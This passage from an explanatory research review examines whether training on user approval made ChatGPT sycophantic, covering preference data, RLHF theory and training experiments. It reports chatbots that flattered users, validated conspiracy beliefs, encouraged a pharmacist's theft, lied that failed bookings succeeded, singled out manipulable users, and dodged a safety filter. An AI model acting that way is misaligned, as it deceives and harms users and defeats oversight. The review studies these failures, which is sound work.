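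Much of the preference was for warranted agreement. When the user's factual claim was valid, the preference gap was about 14% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer agreement.

When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which called for correction, the gap was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. With higher stakes, the overall gap rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. Whether human approval favours agreement, and how strongly, therefore depends on who judges, what they read and what instructions they get.

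The Chatbot Arena figure is probably the most relevant to ChatGPT, because Arena's voters are ordinary users who judge answers to their own questions. A user who describes a quarrel with his brother and votes for the answer that takes his side is giving much the same feedback as a thumbs-up. But Arena users compare two answers, while a thumbs-up applies to only one, and people who visit a site for testing chatbots may not resemble ChatGPT's users.

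Even rewarding agreement with valid claims could encourage sycophancy, because a reward model that can't reliably tell valid claims from invalid ones might learn to score any agreement highly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this risk but did not train a model on the datasets to test it.

There is less evidence that human approval favours social sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets and compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones. The preferred answers had significantly more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to suggest only coping exercises. The published version, *ELEPHANT*, also concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that this version covers four datasets and that the differences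 are small.

The two behaviours that did differ are largely matters of tone. *FIGS* (2026), a later method for evaluating sycophancy, criticises ELEPHANT's scoring for counting warmth as sycophancy. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting" before telling someone to apologise to their sister scores as more sycophantic than the same advice without the sympathy. People may have chosen these answers for their kindness. The lack of a difference in framing is some evidence for this, because accepting a bad premise is closer to what makes sycophantic advice harmful. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the preferred answers more often told users they had done nothing wrong.

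### Users' ratings of harmful conversations

The closest public equivalent to OpenAI's thumbs data comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations with Claude that could disempower users by leaving them with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of an elaborate conspiracy. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner.

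Disempowerment is broader than sycophancy, since an AI can write someone's love letters without agreeing with them. But the two overlap heavily in how they affect users' beliefs. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting a user's picture of reality, and outright fabrication was rare. Severe cases of this kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample.

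For the ratings, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average interaction. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across subject areas.

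The team also looked for signs that users had come to harm. Ratings were again above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, and these users often expressed regret. One group had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly". If they had given a thumbs-up before sending the message, it would have reflected only their satisfaction at that point.

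These data cannot show that users approved *because* Claude validated them. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more sceptical Claude. Someone who spends 80 messages developing a theory about their cosmic destiny may rate everything highly just because they like talking to Claude. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models in controlled experiments, which makes it more plausible that users prefer validation.

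Sharma, McCain and colleagues then tested whether a reward model also favoured disempowering answers, as the users did. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that were especially likely to elicit such answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to choose among them. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

The grader in this test was noisy and sometimes classified identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase like "but you know best". Taken at face value, though, the results mean that Anthropic's users favoured disempowering conversations while its reward model was roughly neutral. A company that added raw thumbs data to such a reward model could therefore introduce that preference. OpenAI gave a similar account of the April update, except that it said its primary reward signal had been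 actively restraining sycophancy.

### When optimisation raises agreement

A slight preference for agreement in the data can have a large effect, because training can exploit it on every prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when RLHF will make a model agree more.

Take a single prompt in which the user states something false, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. RLHF, as described earlier, seeks a high reward $r$ but charges a price $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training finds the exact optimum, the probability of each answer $y$ becomes

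$$\pi(y) \; \propto \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this price. The formulas here keep the earlier meaning.)

Let $W_{\text{agree}}$ be the average weight of the agreeing answers under the starting model, and $W_{\text{correct}}$ the average weight of the correcting ones. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, the agreeing answers end up with a share proportional to $p\,W_{\text{agree}}$ and the correcting answers with a share proportional to $(1-p)\,W_{\text{correct}}$. Dividing one by the other gives

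$$\text{odds of agreeing after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{W_{\text{agree}}}{W_{\text{correct}}}$$

Agreement rises exactly when $W_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $W_{\text{correct}}$. Shapira and colleagues generalise this condition using covariance, showing that training increases any behaviour that is positively correlated with weight among the starting model's answers. The change in probability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is tiny if the starting model was almost certain to correct the user. They prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling.

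When training pressure is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can determine whether it rises. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming, earn 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. Under weaker pressure, with $\beta = 2$, their average weight is 1.35 against 1.65 for corrections, so agreement falls. Under stronger pressure, with $\beta = 0.5$, their average weight is about 41 against 7.4, so the odds of agreeing rise more than fivefold, whereas a developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected them to fall.

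#### How the lean gets into the reward

Shapira and colleagues traced the reward gap back to human choices. Only "mixed pairs", where one answer agrees and the other corrects, can teach the reward model to favour either group over the other. For each mixed pair, take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over all such pairs:

$$B = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer chosen})}{P(\text{correcting answer chosen})}$$

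If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is unlimited data, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward exactly when $B$ is positive. If the fit is imperfect, this still holds as long as $B$ is large enough compared with the errors.

Raters can favour agreement in most pairs without making $B$ positive. For example, they might compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They choose each of the first nine over the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they choose it only 1% of the time. The nine contribute about 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so $B$ is slightly negative and the reward model would favour correction on average.

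Bhattacharjee and colleagues' gaps, which come from newer preference data, reflect how often the agreeable answer won. A win rate is informative about $B$ but does not determine its sign, because $B$ also depends on how lopsided the individual comparisons are.

$B$ might be positive for two fairly natural reasons. Raters may like an answer that supports the user or spares the user's feelings, whether or not they share the user's view. Or they may hold the user's mistaken belief themselves and pick the answer that matches it. The second should happen more often when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such judgements produces more sycophantic models.

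ChatGPT's thumbs data has this property, but the conjecture is untested. The large Chatbot Arena gap on invalid moral claims is consistent with it, but the overall gaps are not, because HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only played the part of users and still favoured agreement slightly more than Arena's voters did. The datasets differ in too many other ways for either comparison to confirm or refute the conjecture.

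#### The test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

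The reward favoured the correction on most prompts, which fits the 2023 finding that people like truth as well as agreement. A 30–40% failure rate is still high for questions with known answers. However, the instructions to agree or to correct may have produced answers that a model would seldom write without them.

The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the lean and applied best-of-N sampling. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the lean favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. Part of this result is almost guaranteed, because a reward model that scores agreeing answers higher will tend to select them. But the team had measured the lean on another model's answers, so the test at least shows that the lean carries over across models.

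They also compared a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning with a matching version after full RLHF. The RLHF version was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts, even though the reward favoured agreement on only a minority of them. This is mathematically possible if that minority had larger gaps or less certain starting answers. The model may also have learned sycophancy from other prompts during training.

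#### The proposed correction

Because the mechanism works through the reward, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. Their Theorem 6 gives the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0, \; \beta \log \frac{W_{\text{agree}}}{W_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training goes ahead as usual. Otherwise, the penalty scales down the agreeing answers' weights until their average equals that of the correcting answers, so the model is as likely to agree as it was before training. Of all the models that agree no more than the starting model, this one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so the developer would keep as much as possible of whatever else the model learned in training.

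The guarantee stops RLHF from adding sycophancy, but it does not remove any the model already had after supervised fine-tuning.

The developer would also need to know which claims are false and to detect agreement reliably, which is hard when a user only hints at a view. A model under training might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper suggests a single penalty that prevents an increase on average. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in training, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

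### An illustrative example with two rewards

A calculation shows how an approval signal could cancel the effect of a better one. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time, so the odds of agreeing are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For simplicity, suppose also that $\beta$ is 1, that all agreeing answers get the same reward, and that all corrections get the same reward. Training then multiplies the odds by $e$ to the power of the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

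If the primary reward favours correction by 1, the odds that the model agrees are $0.25 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.092$, a probability of about 8%. Averaging that reward equally with a feedback reward that favours agreement by 1.5 gives a combined gap of $(-1 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25$ in favour of agreement. The odds then become $0.25 \times e^{0.25} \approx 0.32$, and the model agrees about 24% of the time.

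| Reward used in training | Gap in favour of agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | −1 | 8% |
| Half primary, half a signal with no lean | −0.5 | 13% |
| Half primary, half feedback | +0.25 | 24% |
| Feedback only | +1.5 | 53% |

Agreement triples from 8% to 24%, but users' preference for agreement explains only part of the increase. Weakening the primary reward also contributes, since replacing half of it with a signal that favoured neither agreement nor disagreement would have raised agreement to 13%. OpenAI described both effects in its postmortem.

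Whether feedback appears to raise sycophancy also depends on the comparison. If feedback made up only 30% of the combined reward, the model would agree about 16% of the time. That is less than the 20% it started with, so sycophancy would fall during training. But training on the primary reward alone would have reduced it to 8%, so the feedback would still have raised sycophancy by the definition of a cause used for Claim 2.

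Doing this calculation for the April 25 update would require knowing how often GPT-4o agreed with false claims beforehand, how strongly each reward signal favoured agreement on the training prompts, how OpenAI weighted the signals and how hard it optimised for them. OpenAI has published none of this. Real training also stops short of the exact optimum that the formula assumes.

Preference data can show that training on approval *could* make a model more sycophantic, but not that it did so in a particular run. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had access to Claude 2's reward model and knew that it sometimes favoured sycophantic answers. Even so, they found that optimising for its scores reduced one kind of sycophancy with best-of-N sampling and increased it with reinforcement learning.

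## Experiments that change what a model is rewarded for

To test Claim 2 directly, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, give users' approval more weight in one copy's reward, and compare how sycophantic the copies became. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that did this with real users' ratings. Researchers have come closest by training models on the approval of simulated users and by changing an AI judge's instructions.

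### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the laboratory experiment closest to training on thumbs data. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came out about five months before the April update. They noted that developers had good reasons to want such training, since user feedback is free and satisfied users are good for business.

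The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. They placed it in four settings:

- In "therapy-talk", a user describes a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft, and hopes for encouragement.
- In "political-questions", the wording of a question reveals the user's politics.
- In "action-advice", a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time.
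- In "booking-assistance", a user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in action-advice, where the team found GPT-4o-mini more realistic. The reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability that the simulated user gave to each number:

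$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k \cdot P(\text{rating} = k)$$

A simulated user with a 60% chance of giving a 7 and a 40% chance of giving a 9 would produce a reward of 7.8.

Williams and colleagues labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely. Unlike DPO, KTO can learn from ratings of single answers. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

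Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In political-questions, the chatbot was fairly sycophantic from the start and came to agree strongly with even extreme views. In therapy-talk, one user was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In booking-assistance, the chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of their trips.

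The chatbot learned to do whatever the simulated users approved of, which in two of the settings was agreeing with them. Lying about a booking also earned good ratings, but it isn't sycophancy, because the user has expressed no opinion for the chatbot to agree with. Williams and colleagues saw similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

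### When few users reward bad advice

In these first runs, harmful replies could earn good ratings from every simulated user. The team thought this was unrealistic for therapy-talk, where many people would rate a difficult truth more highly, so they divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice and had profiles that suggested independence.

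Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else appropriately. The team tested this only in therapy conversations.

An illustrative calculation shows why such a small share can be enough. Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. If a share $g$ of users is gameable, a chatbot that encourages everyone changes its average rating by

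$$3g - 4(1 - g)$$

This is positive only if $g$ is above about 57%. But a chatbot that recognises gameable users and encourages only them raises its average rating by $3g$. Training therefore favours this behaviour for any $g$ above zero, as long as there are enough examples to learn from.

The profiles had made gameable users easy to identify, so the team tried less obvious cues, with gameable users making up half of the population. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

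The colour experiment is the study's best evidence that approval caused the behaviour, because nothing else would explain why a chatbot gives worse advice to people who like red. Both groups also talked to the same model after the same training, so the difference between them can't be explained by damage that any further training would have caused.

### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This made little difference, even when those examples were 75% of the data.

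They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In booking-assistance, the filter had access to the tool's errors and was instructed that hiding them from the user was deceptive. Filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. In therapy-talk, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

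Standard tests often failed to reveal the problem. Training on user feedback often left scores unchanged on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The added safety examples improved some scores without making the chatbot's behaviour in therapy-talk much safer.

OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process in April 2025, and these results suggest that having one does not guarantee safety. But an ordinary test would probably have caught HH, the version OpenAI released that month, because its flattery was so widespread that users noticed it almost immediately.

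### How realistic the simulated users are

Williams and colleagues used prompts to set what the simulated users would reward. For gameable users, they assumed that approval favours bad advice, which is a version of Claim 1, and tested how training on that approval changes the model. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would with real people. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic. For example, their booking tool consistently fails, and users in action-advice who make the harmful choice then have a good experience and give higher ratings.

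Anthropic's ratings data, discussed in the previous section, gives the assumption some support, because users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. However, validating a conspiracy theory is different from helping a pharmacist steal, and nobody has measured how many people would reward a model for helping with theft.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems of deploying a chatbot that might harm them. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study makes it more plausible that models can exploit real people's mistakes, although its participants were evaluators rather than users seeking advice.

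*PRISM-X* (2026), a later study, found that simulated conversations don't reproduce the patterns of sycophancy seen in conversations with humans. Chatbots were more sycophantic than the humans they talked to, but less sycophantic than the simulated users. When either a human or the chatbot became more sycophantic, the other tended to become more so in response. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so at its next turn.

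This probably matters little for Williams and colleagues' main results, because their conversations had only one or two turns and the simulated users mainly gave ratings. It would matter more in a simulation of the months-long conversations that some people had with GPT-4o. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than with the short ones.

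### Changing only the judge's instructions

The October 2026 study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose analysis of preference data appears in the previous section, also includes an experiment that changes the reward and little else. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, 40 times on the same 30,823 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, an AI judge scored them, and the training raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average.

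The runs came in 20 pairs. In each pair, one judge followed a rubric that favoured a value such as supportiveness, and the other followed one that favoured its opposite. Another model, Claude Opus, wrote the rubrics from a request that didn't mention sycophancy, but some of them rewarded it anyway. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

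By the end of training, models whose judges favoured the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges favoured its opposite. A neutral judge produced 37.9%. The difference had the same sign in all 20 pairs, and it grew throughout training:

| Training steps | Average gap in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
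| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The pairing makes this a cleaner test of Claim 2 than a comparison of one model before and after training. But the judge was an AI, and its rubrics described values instead of what users had liked. The researchers chose the 20 values from 3,602 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Another 20 values, picked at random, produced gaps in both directions. So a reward that favours agreement can train a model to favour it too, but we can't tell from this experiment how many of the rewards that companies use favour agreement.

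The 3-point gap is also much smaller than the changes Williams and colleagues produced. The studies used different models and measures, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. But a large difference isn't surprising, because Williams and colleagues trained on situations in which users strongly rewarded bad replies, whereas most of the prompts in this experiment were ordinary requests. The formula from Shapira and colleagues also predicts a larger increase in the odds of agreement when agreeing answers earn a larger advantage in reward.

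### Penalising sycophancy

Researchers have also tested the opposite change, in which the reward discourages sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, took advantage of the fact that a reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell sycophantic answers from other answers in labelled examples. They then subtracted the probe's score $S$ from the original reward $R$:

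$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. It was chosen so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward across different answers to the same prompt.

For the test, the openly available chatbot OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems three times each: once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after the user claimed to like the poem, and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Papadatos and Freedman counted how often each stated opinion made the comments more positive than they were with no hint. They measured sycophancy as the difference between the two counts, which would be about zero for a chatbot that ignored the user's opinion.

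The experiment used best-of-N sampling, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments. As the number of comments grew, sycophancy increased with the original reward and decreased with the penalised one. The same chatbot wrote the comments in both cases, so the difference came from the reward used to choose among them.

Nobody retrained the chatbot in this experiment, though. A model in training might learn forms of flattery that the probe doesn't detect, much as the booking chatbot got past its filter.

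*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports training a small model, SmolLM3-3B. Its rewards draw on the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that favours answers that are more common than people predicted. Three reward terms scored how surprisingly common an answer was, how accurate the model's predictions were, and whether the answer was correct. The researchers tried several combinations, and all except the first term alone lowered sycophancy on one of their two datasets.

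Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward did, even though the prediction score doesn't depend on the answer the model gives. The researchers could not explain this, but they suggest that the wording of their prompt may have discouraged agreement whatever the reward was. They also ran each experiment only once, so chance could account for some of the differences. The unexplained result is a good reason to include a control run with an irrelevant reward, because a model's behaviour can improve during training for reasons unrelated to the reward being tested.

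#### GPT-5

OpenAI used a reward against sycophancy to train GPT-5, a commercial model. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published with the model in August 2025, describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, then used the scores as a reward signal in training.

The offline evaluation measured responses to a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy. It compared the most recent version of GPT-4o with GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, and its slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking.

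| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

OpenAI also did a preliminary online measurement on a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These figures are more informative about everyday use because they come from real conversations rather than messages chosen to provoke the behaviour.

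However, GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in other ways, including a new approach to safety training and work to reduce factual errors. OpenAI didn't publish results for a GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy score, so the comparison with GPT-4o can't show how much of the improvement came from that reward. If OpenAI scored the training answers and the test answers in the same way, GPT-5 may also have learned to score well with answers that users would still find flattering.

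A successful penalty also wouldn't show where the original sycophancy came from, because a developer can penalise flattery just as easily whether the model learned it from example answers or from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GPT-5's results suggest that developers can substantially reduce sycophancy during training, but they provide little evidence about whether user approval caused it in GPT-4o.

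OpenAI still used people's preferences in GPT-5. It continuously trained the router, which decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model answers, partly on how often users preferred each response. This training affects which model a user gets, rather than rewarding a model for the content of its answers.

### Sycophancy from training for warmth

Training can also make a model more sycophantic without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, so the models learned to imitate warm answers and received no reward for pleasing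 anyone.

The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points higher, depending on the question set, and 7.4 points higher on average after controlling for model and task. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points.

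To test sycophancy, the researchers added a user's false belief to each question, such as that the capital of France is London. On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was also about 7 points higher when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect an increased tendency to follow the user, and the rest reflects a general loss of accuracy. When the user expressed both emotion and a false belief, the difference rose to 12.1 points.

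Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models performed about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so they had not simply become less capable. Telling models to be warm through a system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

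The rewriting may have taught more than tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions for GPT-4o to validate users' feelings and offer reassurance. A model could easily go from validating feelings to validating beliefs. The result would still concern developers who want a supportive chatbot, since they would probably write similar instructions.

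The warm models had also been through earlier approval training. They were fine-tuned from finished chatbots, and GPT-4o at least had already been trained on users' preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why warmth and agreement are linked. People may tend to avoid contradicting others when they write warmly, so a model could learn the link from ordinary text. Or raters in earlier preference-based training may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Fine-tuning could amplify either pattern. Repeating the experiment on base models would help separate the two explanations.

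Warmth might also be part of how approval produces sycophancy. If people give a thumbs-up to friendly answers, training on their ratings could make a model friendlier, and as a side effect it might agree with users more. This could happen even if users cared only about tone. The thumbs data would still be a cause under the definition used for Claim 2, because the model would have been less sycophantic without it. But a developer could get the same result by training on warm example answers, so a warm and sycophantic chatbot is not by itself evidence of training on approval.

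### Personal information in the prompt

The April update also changed ChatGPT's memory, and information about a user can increase agreement without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 already trained models, including GPT-4o, by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

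The effect was weaker when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the question. The profile then added 3.9 points over the same conversation without one. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy, and this later experiment provides some evidence that it does. The experiment doesn't reproduce the April change, though. The researchers wrote each question to tempt a model into agreeing with the person in the profile, whereas ChatGPT's memory might contain nothing relevant to a user's question.

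## Measurements before and after each stage of training

Developers sometimes save a checkpoint, a copy of the model, at the end of each stage of training. If preference-based training is the main source of sycophancy, sycophancy should be low in the checkpoint saved just before that stage and high in the one saved just after. Several groups compared these checkpoints in 2026. Their results are the strongest challenge to Claim 2, because some models were about as sycophantic before preference-based training as after it.

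The comparison doesn't quite match the definition of a cause used for Claim 2, because sycophancy can fall during a stage even if approval increases it, as in the earlier example with two rewards. Still, if most sycophancy came from approval, a rise at that stage would be easy to see.

### Early tests of base models

Researchers have disagreed about sycophancy in base models since 2022. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount the early results in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large base models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models. Sycophancy increased with model size, and instruction tuning, a form of SFT, increased it further.

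The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) then used OpenAI's base models to rerun one of Perez's tests, which covers opinions on language-processing research. The base models showed little or no sycophancy at any size. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

More recent base models behave like the ones Perez tested. On the same questions, Yang and colleagues found that three open base models sided with the user 67%, 74% and 78% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Newer base models were trained on web text that includes many chatbot conversations, which might explain why they differ from OpenAI's older ones, but none of these studies tested that.

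It is also unclear what agreement means in a base model. In one test item, a researcher called Mark introduces himself and says he disagrees that work on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track. The text continues with "Do you agree or disagree" and a similar claim, then ends with "Answer:". An assistant has learned to answer as someone other than Mark. For a base model, the most likely continuation may be Mark's own answer, so a high score could just mean that the model predicted his answer correctly.

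One check by Yao and colleagues supports this reading. In plain text, the base version of OLMo-2, an open model, gave more weight to "I think the answer is B" than to the same claim from a professor. When the researchers labelled the speakers as user and assistant, the model gave more weight to the professor's claim.

### Three open models, tested at each stage

Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, which have about 7, 8 and 3 billion parameters. Their developers published checkpoints and most of the training data. They used DPO to train OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method called APO to train SmolLM3. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which normally rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

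The researchers used SycEval for capitulation, Perez's questions for mirroring, and ELEPHANT for social sycophancy. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulation | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Capitulation | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Capitulation | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
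| Mirroring | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Mirroring | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Mirroring | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it the same or lower in the other five. By contrast, social sycophancy was 27 to 35 points higher after SFT than in the base models. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

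The 92% figure understates that role somewhat. On the mirroring test, only the part of a score above 50 reflects the user's influence. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above 50 after SFT and 42.0 points above it after DPO, so the excess after SFT was 83% of the excess after DPO. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 92% of the time after SFT, so preference training had little room to raise its score.

OLMo 3's average for social sycophancy also hides large changes in opposite directions. On Reddit posts where commenters had blamed the poster, DPO raised the share of replies that offered emotional validation from 74.0% to 87.6%, and the share that avoided direct guidance from 65.8% to 83.9%. But the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. Of these three measures, the overall score includes only emotional validation. Cheng and colleagues found a similar split in preference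 data. DPO seems to have made OLMo 3 gentler with these posters but also more likely to question their account.

SmolLM3 changed in the other direction when it had to give a one-word verdict. It found the poster not at fault, contrary to the commenters' judgement, on 81.7% of posts after SFT and 54.2% after preference training. Part of that drop came from replies without a readable verdict.

The base models' results are less reliable than those from later stages of training. On the verdict test, SmolLM3's base model cleared 0.2% of posters and OLMo 3's cleared 99.7%, because each gave nearly the same verdict whatever the post said. On the capitulation test, when a base model had to respond to an objection, its prompt ended with the words "Revised Answer:". Text after those words usually contains a new answer, so the high base scores may be weak evidence of how these models respond to disagreement.

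#### The rise after preference training

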